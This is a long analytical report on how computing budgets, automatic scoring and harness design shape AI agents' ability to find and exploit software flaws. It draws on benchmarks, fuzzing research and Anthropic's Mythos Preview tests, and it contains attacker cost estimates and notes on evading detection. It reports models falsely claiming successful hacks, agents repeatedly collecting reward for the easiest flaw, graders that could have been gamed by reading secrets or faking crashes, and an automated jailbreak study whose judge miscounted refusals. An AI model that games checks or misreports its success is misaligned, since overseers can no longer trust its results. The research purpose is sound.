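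The 14-hour figure is uncertain because the suite's tasks are too short to measure such a long horizon accurately, though they can show that it is long. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, reports that the longest task takes 12 hours and only six take eight hours or more. AISI had timed human experts on just over a third of the suite and relied on estimates for the rest. Even with the smaller budget, Claude Mythos Preview solved all six long tasks every time, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so on five and needed more tokens for the sixth.

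Lyptus Research, a non-profit AI safety group in Australia, found a similar effect when it measured models' time horizons, meaning the length of task they complete with a 50% success rate. It used 291 tasks, and ten security professionals helped estimate how long the tasks take people. Clark's *Import AI 452* reports that GPT-5.3 Codex and Claude Opus 4.6 had horizons of 3.1 and 3.2 hours, and that Lyptus estimates horizons have doubled every 5.7 months among models released since 2024. Those horizons assume 2 million tokens per task. With 10 million, GPT-5.3 Codex reached 10.5 hours, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

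The horizon more than tripled with five times the tokens, a slightly better return than AISI found. Part of the gain may come from extra attempts. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, a short web summary, says that Lyptus reran only the tasks GPT-5.3 Codex had failed. If so, the model had a second chance at each of those tasks as well as a larger budget, and it would have solved some of them on a second try with the original 2 million tokens.

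Horizons from different set-ups are not comparable. Peters (2025), in *extending cyber task horizons*, the forerunner of the Lyptus study, found a horizon of six minutes for the best models of June 2025, with one attempt per task. GPT-5.3 Codex, with a horizon of 3.1 hours, came out about eight months later. That increase is about five doublings, or one every seven weeks or so, which is far faster than either study reports. Much of the increase must come from changes in tasks and method.

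Testers often don't report their computing budget. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), AISI's technical paper, checked 61 published sources on tests outside security and found that 42 gave no token limit. *CT0* (2026) argues that a Cybench score reported without a budget reflects the budget as much as the model.

### Where extra computing stops helping

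McFadyen and colleagues looked for plateaus by measuring how much each model gained over the last doubling of its token budget. On the 71 CTF tasks, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens. But a model counted as improving if its success rate was rising by at least one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens, a threshold low enough that a model close to its limit could meet it.

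Other subjects gave different results. On HealthBench, a set of medical questions, all six models stopped improving within 16,000 tokens. On SWE-Bench Pro, which tests software repair, raising the budget from 16 to 30 million tokens added only 0.3 points. AISI's explanation is that more computing helps most when an agent can check its own work, as it can by running an exploit. This fits HealthBench but is less convincing for SWE-Bench Pro, because an agent repairing software can also run its code. SWE-Bench Pro's usual budget may already have been large enough for almost everything these models could solve.

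The failed attempts give some support to Sanfilippo's claim that searches saturate. On SWE-Bench Pro, HealthBench and the mathematics test FrontierMath, well over four-fifths of the failed attempts ended because the model kept submitting much the same answer, even with tokens left. On TerminalBench, where agents carry out long tasks at a command line, more than a third of the failures ran out of tokens instead. McFadyen and colleagues did not do this analysis for the hacking tasks, so it is unclear which pattern hacking follows.

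With the same total budget, ten short attempts did better on average than one long attempt on all five tests outside security. The gain was 28 points on HealthBench but only 6 on TerminalBench and 3 on SWE-Bench Pro, probably because each attempt on the last two needs many tokens to make progress. The newest models gained less from splitting the budget, and some did worse. For long tasks with a good model, a few long attempts may therefore be a better use of the budget than many short ones, although the formula 1 − (1 − p)^k seems to imply the opposite.

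*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) used public results on four tests of general ability to examine whether a weaker model can make up for its weakness by using more tokens. Scores levelled off as token use grew, for models from every period studied, and models with more training scored higher at every level of token use. Ruiloba Portilla wrote the paper on a fellowship with the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants international limits on the computing used to train AI. Such limits would achieve less if people could get the same ability by using more computing to run a model.

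He estimates that a model trained with a tenth of the computing needs about 25 times as much computing to run, or 1.4 orders of magnitude more, to perform equally well. His example gives a smaller factor. To score 70% on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, a model trained with 10^24 arithmetic operations needs 1.6 million tokens, while one trained with 10^25 needs 111,300, a difference of a factor of about 14, or 1.2 orders of magnitude. Both figures are within the range of one to two orders of magnitude that Villalobos and Atkinson had estimated earlier.

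If a similar rate applied to hacking, an attacker with the weaker model would need 14 to 25 times as many tokens for the same result. At an equal price per token, a $10 attempt would then cost $140 to $250, which many attackers could afford. But extra tokens can make up for a weaker model only below that model's plateau, and results on science questions don't show where the plateau is for hacking. The analysis also compares different models that used different numbers of tokens, rather than giving one model more and more tokens, as AISI did. It leaves out repeated attempts, which matter a good deal to an attacker.

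### What the test tasks supply

All the hacking results above come from tasks that someone built or chose because they have a solution. An attacker who picks a real program can't be sure it has a flaw the agent could exploit. Suppose each success on solvable targets costs $57, as in the fourth row of the table, but only one target in 50 has such a flaw. The attacker can't tell which one it is and pays for attempts on all of them, so the cost per success rises to $2,850. In practice, it is also harder to find the budget that gives the lowest cost per success, because the attacker needs some successes before they can estimate how the success rate changes with budget.

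In the AISI data, models also learned whether they had completed the task, and McFadyen and colleagues had no hacking results without this feedback for comparison. They could make the comparison for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, where repeated submissions added 25 points when the model learned whether each answer was right, but only 9 when it didn't. On TerminalBench and FrontierMath, the feedback made no significant difference to eventual success. Hacking may be closer to those two because an agent can often test an exploit itself, but an agent looking for valuable documents has no similar way to check whether it has succeeded.

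In these tests, a failed attempt uses up tokens but has no other consequence. On a live network, if each turn carried a 0.1% risk of detection, only 37% of attempts would get through all of Irregular's 1,000 turns undetected. The success rate could then rise at first and fall later, as extra turns lost more attempts to detection than they added in solved tasks. A token budget doesn't show how many times an agent risked detection, because the agent uses some tokens to think between actions.

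### Fuzzing and the cost of finding something new

Fuzzing provides a longer record of how more computing affects automated searches of real programs. In *Fuzzing*, Böhme and Falk (2020) used more than four years of processor time to test almost 300 open-source programs with two popular fuzzers. They found that the computing required depends on whether the search is for the same flaws or new ones.

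Doubling the number of machines halves the time needed to find the same flaws, and 512 machines find in under a minute what one machine finds in nearly six hours. But each additional flaw found in the same time takes a multiple of the machines that the last one did. Böhme and Falk give a hypothetical example in which Google no longer finds flaws with 25,000 machines, so it uses 2.5 million for a month and finds five more. Once Google has fixed those, an attacker with the same fuzzer would need about 250 million machines to find another five in a month.

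Their model of this is the same piece of probability as before, applied to many flaws at once. If a random input triggers flaw i with probability p_i, then after n inputs the expected number of flaws found is

S(n) = Σ [1 − (1 − p_i)^n]

Suppose one in 1,000 of a fuzzer's inputs triggers the first flaw, one in 10,000 the second, one in 100,000 the third, and so on. Then 10,000 inputs will probably find the first two flaws, but finding the third takes about 100,000 and the fourth about a million. The fuzzer needs ten times as many inputs for each additional flaw, even though it works as well as before.

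Böhme and Falk estimated results for hundreds of machines from records of single machines. They shortened the times, so that an hour on one machine counted as half an hour on two. This assumes that machines can share their discoveries instantly, which makes the results optimistic. The pattern also varied between programs. On three of six programs they studied with the fuzzer AFL, even exponential growth in machines didn't produce steady progress. On another, progress suddenly sped up after a long search, perhaps because the fuzzer had reached a new part of the program.

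Language models may well follow the same pattern. AISI found that each doubling of tokens adds about the same success, which is the same logarithmic shape, and a wide spread of difficulty could produce both results. But AISI counted successes on a fixed set of tasks, not new flaws in software that people had already searched. An agent also builds on what it learned earlier in its run, whereas a fuzzer learns little more than which inputs reached new code. A direct test would keep the model fixed, run more and more searches on the same real program, and count the distinct, previously unreported flaws.

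If language models do follow the fuzzing law, a defender who searches first and fixes what the search finds gains a large advantage over an attacker with the same model and a similar budget. The attacker would then have to spend several times as much to find anything new. The advantage may not last, because Böhme and Falk kept their fuzzers fixed, while AI companies keep replacing their models. In AISI's figures for the best models, doubling the time horizon takes roughly three times as many tokens. AISI had estimated in February 2026 that new models doubled the time horizon every 4.7 months at a constant budget. An attacker could therefore get about the same improvement by waiting five months for a better model as by tripling the budget now.

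## Experiments with automatic scoring in place of human judgement

An attacker can improve an existing agent without waiting for a better model, by using an automatic score to see which changes help. Wei and colleagues tested how much an agent can improve this way without hints from people or stronger models.

### Five uses of a small computing budget

Wei and colleagues built an agent from Qwen2.5-32B-Coder-Instruct, an open-weight model from 2024, and an existing harness for capture-the-flag (CTF) tasks. They used three sets of tasks. InterCode CTF comes from a competition for high school students. After removing ten unsolvable tasks from it, they kept 54 for practice and 36 for testing. NYU CTF has 200 tasks from a university competition, and Cybench has 40 from four other competitions. An attempt scored one if the agent found the hidden string and zero otherwise.

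| Use of computing | What changes | Possible against an irreversible target? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated attempts | The agent clears its memory and starts again | No | Clear gains, which shrink as attempts increase |
| Longer attempts | The agent gets up to 30 rounds instead of 10 | Yes | Clear gains, though the agent often got stuck repeating one command |
| Rewritten instructions | The model revises its task description after each failure | No | The highest success rate for the budget |
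| Self-training | The model trains on its own 33 successful practice attempts | Yes, if done beforehand | Better results on new tasks of the same kind, but longer training made attempts less varied |
| Workflow search | The same model proposes new versions of the harness | Yes, if done beforehand | Better first attempts, but erratic progress |

To measure repeated attempts, Wei and colleagues typically ran each task 12 times and calculated the chance that k of those runs, picked at random, would include a success. If c of the 12 runs succeeded, the chance is

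pass@k = 1 − C(12 − c, k) / C(12, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. A task with three successes in 12 runs has a pass@1 of 25% and a pass@4 of about 75%.

They then compared the five methods on the InterCode test tasks, with a budget of 8 hours on one H100, an Nvidia chip for AI work, at a cost of less than $36. The original agent solved 58% of the tasks on average in a single attempt. The budget was enough to raise this rate by more than 40% in relative terms, to at least 81%, or about 29 of the 36 tasks instead of 21.

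Much of this gain probably comes from repeated attempts. The 58% is for one attempt, while the best results in the resettable case allow several. If every task had the same 58% chance of success, a second attempt would raise the total to 82%. Real tasks vary in difficulty, so reaching 82% takes more than two attempts, but the agent doesn't have to get better at hacking. The comparison between rewriting the instructions and plain repetition is better evidence of improvement, because the agent solved more tasks with rewriting in the same number of attempts. Each rewrite takes only one extra call to the model.

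For irreversible targets, where only the first attempt counts, preparation takes practice tasks and many trial runs, so a small amount of computing power achieves less. Wei and colleagues conclude that when computing power is limited, the main risk is in resettable environments. However, they did not test the agent on an irreversible target. For both resettable and irreversible cases, they used the same CTF tasks, in which a clumsy command did no lasting damage.

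The experiment is also old for this field. A 2026 model would probably solve most of the student tasks on its first attempt, so anyone repeating the experiment would need harder tasks.

### Reinforcement learning on security tasks

Self-training is a simple relative of reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training makes the rewarded behaviour more likely. AI companies can now get security tasks for such training from outside suppliers such as Bugcrowd, which runs programmes that pay people for reporting flaws. Brumley (2026), a professor at Carnegie Mellon University and Bugcrowd's chief AI and science officer, says in the conference talk *Teaching AI to Find Real Vulnerabilities* that he supplies some partner companies with up to 10,000 training environments a month. Some of the environments use newly discovered flaws, which a model is unlikely to have memorised.

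According to SiliconANGLE (2026), Bugcrowd offers hundreds of thousands of environments built from open-source programs. Agents have to find a flaw, trigger it, assess whether an attacker could exploit it, and repair it, and they receive a score at every step. Bugcrowd argues that most security training stops before models learn to prove that a flaw is real and exploitable. This may be right, but Bugcrowd has a commercial interest in the claim because it sells these environments. No study published in 2026 seems to compare the same model before and after such training, so it is hard to say how much of the recent progress comes from it.

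The training still takes skilled people. Brumley says someone has to build the automatic check, read the records for signs of memorisation or cheating, and decide what to do when a model finds a real flaw the designer didn't know about. He calls this expertise the continuing constraint. If he is right, researchers who use automatic scoring don't have to supervise each attempt, but they still have to design the score.

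### Automated search for better harnesses

An attacker who can't train a model can still change its harness, and a program can make the changes. AgentFlow (Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes each harness in a formal language and uses an optimiser to propose edits. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (Riegler, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) reports that AgentFlow, using an open-weight model, found ten zero-days in a widely used web browser. The browser's maker confirmed all ten. Two were critical flaws that let an attacker escape the sandbox, the barrier meant to contain malicious web pages.

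AgentFlow ran for seven days on 192 GPUs, the processors that run AI models. That is about 32,000 GPU-hours, or 4,000 times the budget in Wei and colleagues' comparison. At the same hourly price, it would cost about $145,000, or $14,500 per flaw, which is competitive with the cost of months of an expert's time. But these figures don't show how much the harness search contributed, because an ordinary harness might have found some of the same flaws with that much computing.

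*MetaVul* (Ceka, Garg and colleagues, 2026) provides a cleaner test, though only of detecting flaws, not exploiting them. Its optimiser reads the results of all earlier harnesses and proposes a new one. A separate agent then uses the new harness to examine pairs of functions, one vulnerable and one repaired, and must classify both correctly. Ceka and colleagues ran the search on 202 pairs, froze the resulting harnesses, and tested them on 430 pairs from another dataset.

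DeepSeek V4 Flash improved the most on the new pairs, by 25.8 percentage points. Its accuracy became 2.9 times as high, which implies a rise from about 14% to 39%. Tossing a coin for each function would get both right 25% of the time, so the improved agent did better than chance but still got most pairs wrong. Harnesses found with Claude Opus 4.6 also improved the newer Claude Opus 5 by up to 14.7 points without another search, so at least some of the improvements transferred between models.

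Wang and others, cited by Ceka and colleagues, found that when the search and the evaluation use the same tasks, most of the improvement disappears on new ones. An attacker who tunes a harness on CTF tasks may therefore improve an agent's performance on those tasks without making it better at attacking companies.

A good harness can also hide how much people contributed. Riegler and colleagues tested a model with 1.2 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards, on a program with nine planted flaws. With a harness that included hand-written patterns and hand-made exploits, the model found all nine. Without those parts it triggered none of them, although it named the right line of code for two.

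For harder targets, the model seems to matter more than the harness. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) gave nine models 41 known flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, along with the patch for each. The models had to write exploits for the flaws, with three runs per flaw and 300 turns per run. With OpenAI's own harness, GPT-5.5 ran code of its choice through one flaw, which it had not managed with the standard harness. Claude Mythos Preview did so through 18 flaws with the standard harness.

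Lee and Brumley also tried prompting the models during the task, for instance when a model had gone 50 turns without submitting anything. With these prompts, GPT-5.5 built the basic components of an exploit for 22 flaws instead of 13, but Gemini 3.1 Pro did so for only 8 instead of 16, partly because technical errors ended more of its runs early. A search for better harnesses may therefore have to start again with each new model, even though some improvements transfer.

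### When the easiest flaw earns the reward

All these methods depend on the score rewarding the right thing. Brumley's talk describes the common mistake of assuming that a program contains only one relevant flaw. If every crash earns the same reward, a model can keep collecting it by finding the easiest flaw repeatedly. If the score accepts only the flaw the designer had in mind, the model gets nothing for finding another real flaw. Telling the model where to look avoids both problems, but the model then no longer has to search the whole program, which is much of the work.

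Brumley doesn't say how often models settle for the easiest flaw, but he has some evidence that unexpected flaws are common. He led the winning team in the Cyber Grand Challenge, a contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. He says half of the contest's hand-made programs contained flaws the organisers didn't know about, although designing it had cost about $60 million. In DARPA's later AI Cyber Challenge, competitors found 18 unintended flaws.

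*SEC-bench Pro* (2026) gives agents a type of flaw and the source files to review, but some agents trigger a different flaw from the intended one. The benchmark therefore runs each submission on three versions of the program. If a submission also crashes the fully patched version, the agent may have found a new flaw. Two of the findings were zero-days in V8, and Google paid $20,000 for one of them. A check that ran only the old version would have recorded these findings as solutions to the assigned task.

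Brumley's solution is to have the agent audit the whole program. The agent submits as many crashing inputs as it likes, and the grader runs them, groups those that trigger the same flaw, and adds any new flaws to its list. The score combines two measures:

recall = distinct flaws found / all flaws on the list

precision = valid submissions / all submissions

Suppose a program has ten known flaws, and an agent submits 20 inputs that all trigger the same one. A simple crash counter would give the agent 20 rewards. Under Brumley's scheme, the agent would score 100% for precision but only 10% for recall.

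The grader has to determine whether two crashes have the same cause. Brumley's team compares which functions were running when the program failed, as software companies do when they sort crash reports. This method is useful but fallible, since one flaw can cause crashes in several places. Recall also counts only known flaws, so an agent loses no points for missing an unknown one, even though unknown flaws matter most to an attacker looking for zero-days.

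### Models that report their own success

Offensive work is much harder to automate because models cannot reliably judge their own results, so someone has to build a separate check. Brumley reports that models readily claim to have hacked a program without demonstrating it. He therefore requires them to supply an input that makes the program misbehave, and the grader runs the program on that input.

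Riegler and colleagues compared an AI judge's scores with a human reader's. They made 225 automated attempts to get harmful instructions from each of two chatbots, and a model from a rival company judged the answers. The judge counted 40% of the attempts on Claude Sonnet 4 as successful, but one of the researchers read those answers and found no usable harmful content in any of them. For GPT-4o, the judge counted 60.9% of the attempts as successful and the researcher counted 45.8%.

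The judge had often scored well-organised refusals as cooperation. One person checked the answers and kept no record of individual decisions, so the exact rates are uncertain. Two automated graders using a stricter published rubric put Claude at 5% and 12%, still far below 40%. The experiment tested chatbots' answers, not software, but an agent guided by such a judge could improve its score without succeeding at an attack. People would then have to sort the results, as in the earlier calculation about false reports.

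Agents can also fail to notice that they have succeeded. In *Ulysses* (2026), a system that attacks web applications, if an outside check has confirmed an agent's exploit, that result overrides the agent's report of failure. The system also keeps a separate list of confirmed exploits, and an agent's claim alone is not enough to add one.

Lee and Brumley scored exploits entirely with automatic tests instead of model judges. They divided exploitation into 16 steps, from reaching the faulty code to running code of the attacker's choice, and built a test for each. In many of the tests, the grader creates a random value and checks whether the exploit can read it or put it where it should not be. The grader runs three rounds with fresh values, and the agent gets credit only if all three succeed. The tests had to be built carefully, because early versions would have let an agent read the grader's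 secrets or fake a crash. Lee and Brumley had to close both loopholes.

The finer scale separates the models much more clearly than a simple crash test. In the main experiment, GPT-5.5 triggered 27 of the 41 flaws and Mythos triggered 37, so a score based on triggering would make them look fairly similar. But Mythos ran its own code through 18 of the flaws and GPT-5.5 through none. In his talk, Brumley gave much higher figures for this step, 73% for Mythos and 68% for GPT-5.5. It is unclear what changed between the two sets of results. The paper's figures are easier to interpret because the paper states the budget and the harness.

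### Which objectives a machine can check

Wei and colleagues claim that security tasks inherently have perfect verifiers, citing examples such as deciphering a message or getting into a restricted database. These objectives are among the easiest to check. The table ranks a wider range of objectives, from easiest to hardest to measure on real software.

| Objective | What a verifier would need | Main weakness |
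|---|---|---|
| Memory crash | A copy of the program and a tool that detects memory errors | Many crashes are useless to an attacker |
| Capture of a secret | A known secret in a protected place | Someone has to put it there |
| Money moved | Account balances before and after | Few payment systems can be copied |
| Logic or design flaw | The rules the program is supposed to follow | Often nobody has written them down |
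| Severity | Knowledge of who uses the program and for what | The answer differs between users |
| Stealth | The victim's monitoring and the reactions of its staff | Silence may mean only that nobody has responded yet |
| Intelligence value | Knowledge of what the recipient needs and already knows | The answer may take months |

The claim holds for a planted secret, nearly holds for memory crashes, and can hold for money in some systems. It fails for the other four.

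Memory crashes have the best record on real software. *FuzzingBrain V2* (Sheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that found 36 of 40 flaws from the final of the AI Cyber Challenge. It also found 29 zero-days in 12 open-source projects, and the maintainers confirmed and fixed all of them. But crash detectors miss some serious flaws. Lee and Brumley found that flaws in the part of V8 that translates JavaScript into machine code rarely cause a crash, because the translator produces wrong code without damaging memory at the time.

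A secret is more accurate evidence, because an agent is very unlikely to guess a long random string. ExploitBench shows that this method can work on real software, but Lee and Brumley had to add about 1,000 lines of code to V8's test program. An intruder can't plant a secret on a victim's computer in advance. They can check whether a stolen password works, but only by logging in, which the victim may notice.

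If a cryptocurrency's records and code are public, an attacker could test a theft on a private copy and measure the proceeds exactly. Theft from a bank is harder to score, because outsiders can't copy the bank's internal systems and the bank may reverse a transfer days later. Neither Wei and colleagues nor Lee and Brumley tested theft, so their results provide little evidence about how well agents would learn if scored on the amount stolen.

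For logic and design flaws, such as the web shop that shows customers each other's orders, the difficulty is stating what the program should do. *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* (2026) says some flaws are hard to express as automatic checks and need manual review or specialist knowledge, but that agents can help by suggesting where a flaw might be and setting up the tests themselves. An agent could also try to work out the rules from the program's code. But if the designer made a mistake, the agent may take it for a rule, and the check will then accept the behaviour it should catch.

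Severity can be partly measured. The 16 steps of ExploitBench show how much control an exploit gives, but not how much harm it could do, which depends on where people use the software. Brumley suggests using the price someone would pay for an exploit as a rough guide to its severity. This makes sense for a finished exploit, as with the $20,000 that Google paid, but waiting for people to review each finding before setting a price is too slow to guide thousands of attempts.

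There is much less evidence on stealth. Wei and colleagues mention locked accounts and blocked internet addresses. An attacker can at least see from these that something went wrong, but would get no such sign from a defender who watches quietly. An attacker could install common security products on a copy of the network and reward the agent for avoiding alarms, but the agent would only learn to avoid those products with those settings. It would not learn how an administrator would react to an unfamiliar login at night.

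The value of stolen intelligence is the hardest to score. A document may be genuine and secret but contain nothing new to a government. An agent could count files marked confidential or have a model rate them, but the model's rating could be as unreliable as the one Riegler and colleagues tested. A spy agency would probably still need analysts to read the material, and their working hours would limit how much feedback the agent could get.

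## Automated searches for flaws in real software

Memory crashes are easy to verify, so the largest automated searches of real software have mostly looked for them. The best-known results come from Anthropic, which announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and at first gave it only to selected companies and open-source developers. Anthropic's researchers had a copy of every program they searched.

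### Mythos Preview on open-source programs

Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, describe a fairly simple harness. It puts the program and its source code in an isolated container and gives the model a prompt of about a paragraph asking it to find a security flaw. The model reads the code, runs the program to test its suspicions, and reports either that it found no flaw or a flaw with an input that demonstrates it. Hundreds of copies of the model would tend to find the same flaw, so each concentrates on a different file. The model first rates the files from 1 to 5 by how likely they are to contain something interesting, and the search starts with the highest-rated ones. Finally, another copy of the model filters out reports that are false or trivial.

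In the broadest test, the researchers ran several models once on each of about 7,000 entry points, the places where a program accepts outside input, in roughly 1,000 open-source projects. They graded the worst crash from each run on five levels, from a basic crash to full control of the program. Mythos Preview produced 595 crashes at the two lowest levels and took full control of ten fully patched targets. The older Claude Opus 4.6 produced about 250 to 275 crashes at the two lowest levels and never got past the third. All the projects belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that continuously fuzzes open-source software, so many of the easy crashes had already been fixed.

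The search of the operating system OpenBSD gives the clearest cost figures. About 1,000 runs cost less than $20,000 in total and found a 27-year-old flaw, the one Sanfilippo uses as his example, along with several dozen other findings. The run that found the old flaw cost under $50, but Carlini and colleagues warn that this figure makes sense only in hindsight, because nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. An attacker who wanted that flaw would have had to budget for the whole search.

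The runs covered different files, and in most of them the agent probably never read the faulty code, so it doesn't follow that each run had a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding the flaw. An agent on the right file may have had a much better chance, which would help an attacker who could guess the file.

Anthropic's search of the video library FFmpeg with a language model took several hundred runs and cost roughly $10,000. It found several flaws, including a 16-year-old one that years of fuzzing and human review had missed. Böhme and Falk's finding that each new flaw takes exponentially more computing power to find applies to a fixed method of searching. A language model searches differently, so it can find flaws cheaply in software where fuzzers have almost stopped making progress. Whether the model also needs exponentially more computing power for each new flaw is still unknown, since Anthropic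 has not published how its findings per run changed as the searches went on.

### From a flaw to a working exploit

Mythos Preview's advantage over Anthropic's other models is much larger at exploiting flaws than at finding or triggering them. The table compares it with the older Opus 4.6 on two tests and with Opus 4.8, which came out after Mythos Preview, on the two tests of patches described below.

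| Test | Mythos Preview | Other Anthropic model |
|---|---|---|
| 7,000 entry points | 595 low-level crashes, 10 full takeovers | Opus 4.6: about 250 to 275 crashes, no takeovers |
| Flaws in Firefox 147 | 181 working exploits | Opus 4.6: 2 |
| 18 Firefox patches | 14 flaws triggered, 8 exploited | Opus 4.8: 11 triggered, 2 exploited |
| 21 Windows patches | 18 flaws triggered, 8 exploited | Opus 4.8: 15 triggered, none exploited |

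The 181 Firefox exploits are successful attempts, not distinct flaws. Tom's Hardware gives the success rate as 72.4%, which implies 250 attempts, with partial success in a further 11.6%. The researchers tested the part of the browser that handles web pages, but without the sandbox around it, so an attacker would usually need at least one more exploit to take over a visitor's computer.

Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, or less than 1% of the time, so it needed at least 70 times as many attempts per success as Mythos Preview. If attempts cost a few dollars each, an attacker using Opus 4.6 could still afford an exploit. But both successes may have come from the easiest flaw, and Opus 4.6 never took full control in 7,000 runs on other software. As Sanfilippo argues, more computing power probably makes up for a weaker model on some flaws but doesn't help with others.

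Mythos Preview also failed to exploit flaws it found in some important targets. After several thousand scans of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, it found flaws that an attacker could trigger over a network, but the kernel's layered defences stopped it from exploiting any of them. It did write nearly a dozen exploits that give full control to someone who already has an ordinary account on the machine. It also couldn't exploit a flaw it found in a virtual machine monitor, the software that separates one cloud customer's programs from another's.

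The Linux result is close to what Heelan asked AI companies to publish, except that Anthropic doesn't say how many tokens it used. Several thousand failures are good evidence that these flaws are hard for this model, but weaker evidence about how it would do with ten times the budget.

*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, May 2026) reported results on ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 known flaws. The model gets the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it, and has two hours to get its own code running on the target. Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 tasks (17%), or 226 if successes through a different flaw are included. The corresponding figures for Opus 4.6 were 15 and 36. The main test switched off several common defences, which made the tasks easier than real attacks, but the two-hour limit made them harder. University researchers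 built the benchmark, but Anthropic ran the tests on its own models.

Skilled people can sometimes make up for a weaker model. Mythos Preview found and exploited a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system with no human involvement after the first request. According to Carlini and colleagues, an outside security company had already shown that Opus 4.6 could exploit the same flaw, but only with human guidance.

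### Heelan's small interpreter

*On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs* describes an experiment that Heelan ran before Mythos Preview existed, using models that anyone could buy. He built agents on Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and gave them a zero-day that one of his own agents had found in QuickJS, a small program that runs JavaScript. Across six scenarios with different goals and defences, the agents wrote over 40 distinct exploits. GPT-5.2 solved all six scenarios and Opus 4.5 solved four.

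Each agent had ten runs of up to 30 million tokens, which cost about $30 per run with Opus 4.5. This was enough for every task except the hardest, for which Heelan had switched on many defences and removed the interpreter's built-in functions for accessing files. GPT-5.2 solved it with 50 million tokens in just over three hours, for about $50. Heelan ran four agents in parallel, so he puts the true cost nearer $150. The $50 covers only the successful run, as does the $50 figure for OpenBSD, where the whole search cost $20,000.

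Heelan cautions that success against QuickJS doesn't show that the same models could exploit a browser, because QuickJS has about a tenth as much code as the interpreters in Chrome and Firefox, or less, and is at least ten times less complex. He also notes that the agents used known gaps in protections, as human exploit writers usually do, and didn't find a new and general way to defeat any of them.

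The later results partly support Heelan's caution. Opus 4.6, a newer model than the one he used, nearly always failed on Firefox's JavaScript engine, even without the sandbox. Within a few months, Mythos Preview usually succeeded on the same target. On hard targets, a new model achieved far more than Heelan could have by adding runs.

### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge is a better test of unattended work because its organisers planted the flaws and knew where they were. In the final in summer 2025, systems from seven teams worked without human help for about 143 hours on tasks built from real open-source projects. According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the teams together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and patched 43. In the semifinal a year earlier, they found 37%.

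Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed the competition's records and the teams' code. Several of these researchers work at Georgia Tech, which was part of the winning team, though they also report that team's failures. To see how hard the tasks were, they ran an ordinary fuzzer three times on each vulnerable entry point, for up to six hours each time. It found 34 of the 63 flaws, including 30 of the 40 in C programs but only 4 of the 23 in Java programs, partly because Java programs often accept only inputs with a complicated structure. The teams' systems found 22 flaws that the fuzzer missed, and Zhang and colleagues credit language models with most of that gain.

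Unreliable systems, rather than a shortage of money, held the teams back. Each team had $85,000 for cloud computing and $50,000 for language models, but five of the seven used less than a quarter of the language-model budget. The systems that came second and third stopped working partway through the final. Another produced over 1,200 inputs for one flaw, ran out of resources and crashed. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a system that reliably applied standard techniques would have finished in the top three. An attacker can log in and restart a crashed program, so the competition probably understates what the same tools could do with an hour of human attention a day.

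DARPA's often-quoted figure of $152 per task can be mistaken for the cost of finding a flaw. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* puts total spending at $359,000, including $82,000 on language models, and defines a task success as a patch, an assessment of a report, an input that triggers a flaw, or a linked set of these. At $152 each, $359,000 would pay for about 2,400 successes, far more than there were flaws. Dividing the total by the 54 planted flaws found gives about $6,600 per flaw. That is too high for one attacker, since seven teams did much the same work and the money also paid for patches, but it is closer than $152 to the cost of finding a new flaw.

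The teams also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18 in August 2025, while Zhang and colleagues count 25 in ten projects. DARPA then offered prizes for using the systems on important open-source software, and by March 2026 the finalists had found another 83 flaws in more than 30 packages, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

### How quickly a patch becomes an exploit

Attackers can exploit known flaws that their victims haven't patched instead of finding new ones. A patch shows roughly where the flaw was, so an attacker can compare the old and new versions of the program to work out what the maker repaired. This used to take skilled people days or weeks. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, cite a 2020 analysis by the security company Mandiant in which 16 of 25 patched flaws took attackers a month or more to exploit.

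In one test, Anthropic's models received 18 security patches for Firefox's JavaScript engine, with three attempts per patch and 3 million tokens per attempt. Mythos Preview triggered its first flaw in about 12 minutes and had triggered 13 within 40 minutes. It produced its first working exploit in just under an hour and had eight in roughly 12 hours. An exploit counted only if it could read a random secret outside the engine's reach, and only on the unpatched version.

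Mozilla publishes fixes in Firefox's open source code before it ships the repaired browser. The median gap for these 18 patches was 19 days, during which an attacker could read the fix but ordinary users couldn't install it. That gap might have been just about safe against a human expert working in a hurry.

The second test used 21 patches for the Windows kernel, for which no source code is available. Mythos Preview triggered 18 of the patched flaws within six hours, for about $2,200 in model fees. It then wrote eight exploits that give an ordinary user full control. These cost $15,700, or about $2,000 per exploit, including failed attempts. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited. The model triggered 13 of these and fully exploited one that Microsoft had rated unlikely.

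Press reports differ on how long the exploits took. SecurityWeek says 18 hours for all eight Windows exploits, while Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* gives 5.7 hours for the longest. The shorter time is probably from the test of triggering the flaws. If so, Xiao and colleagues overstate the speed when they say one person could work through a month's patches in an afternoon, though a weekend would be enough. Windows patches typically take a week to reach 90% of the computers in a managed fleet, and the forced restart comes on day 11.

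These exploits are only part of an attack. The Firefox exploits work against the engine alone, not the whole browser. The Windows ones require the attacker to already be running programs on the victim's machine. Xiao and colleagues also left out choosing victims, delivering the exploit and avoiding detection.

### Smart contracts, where success is money

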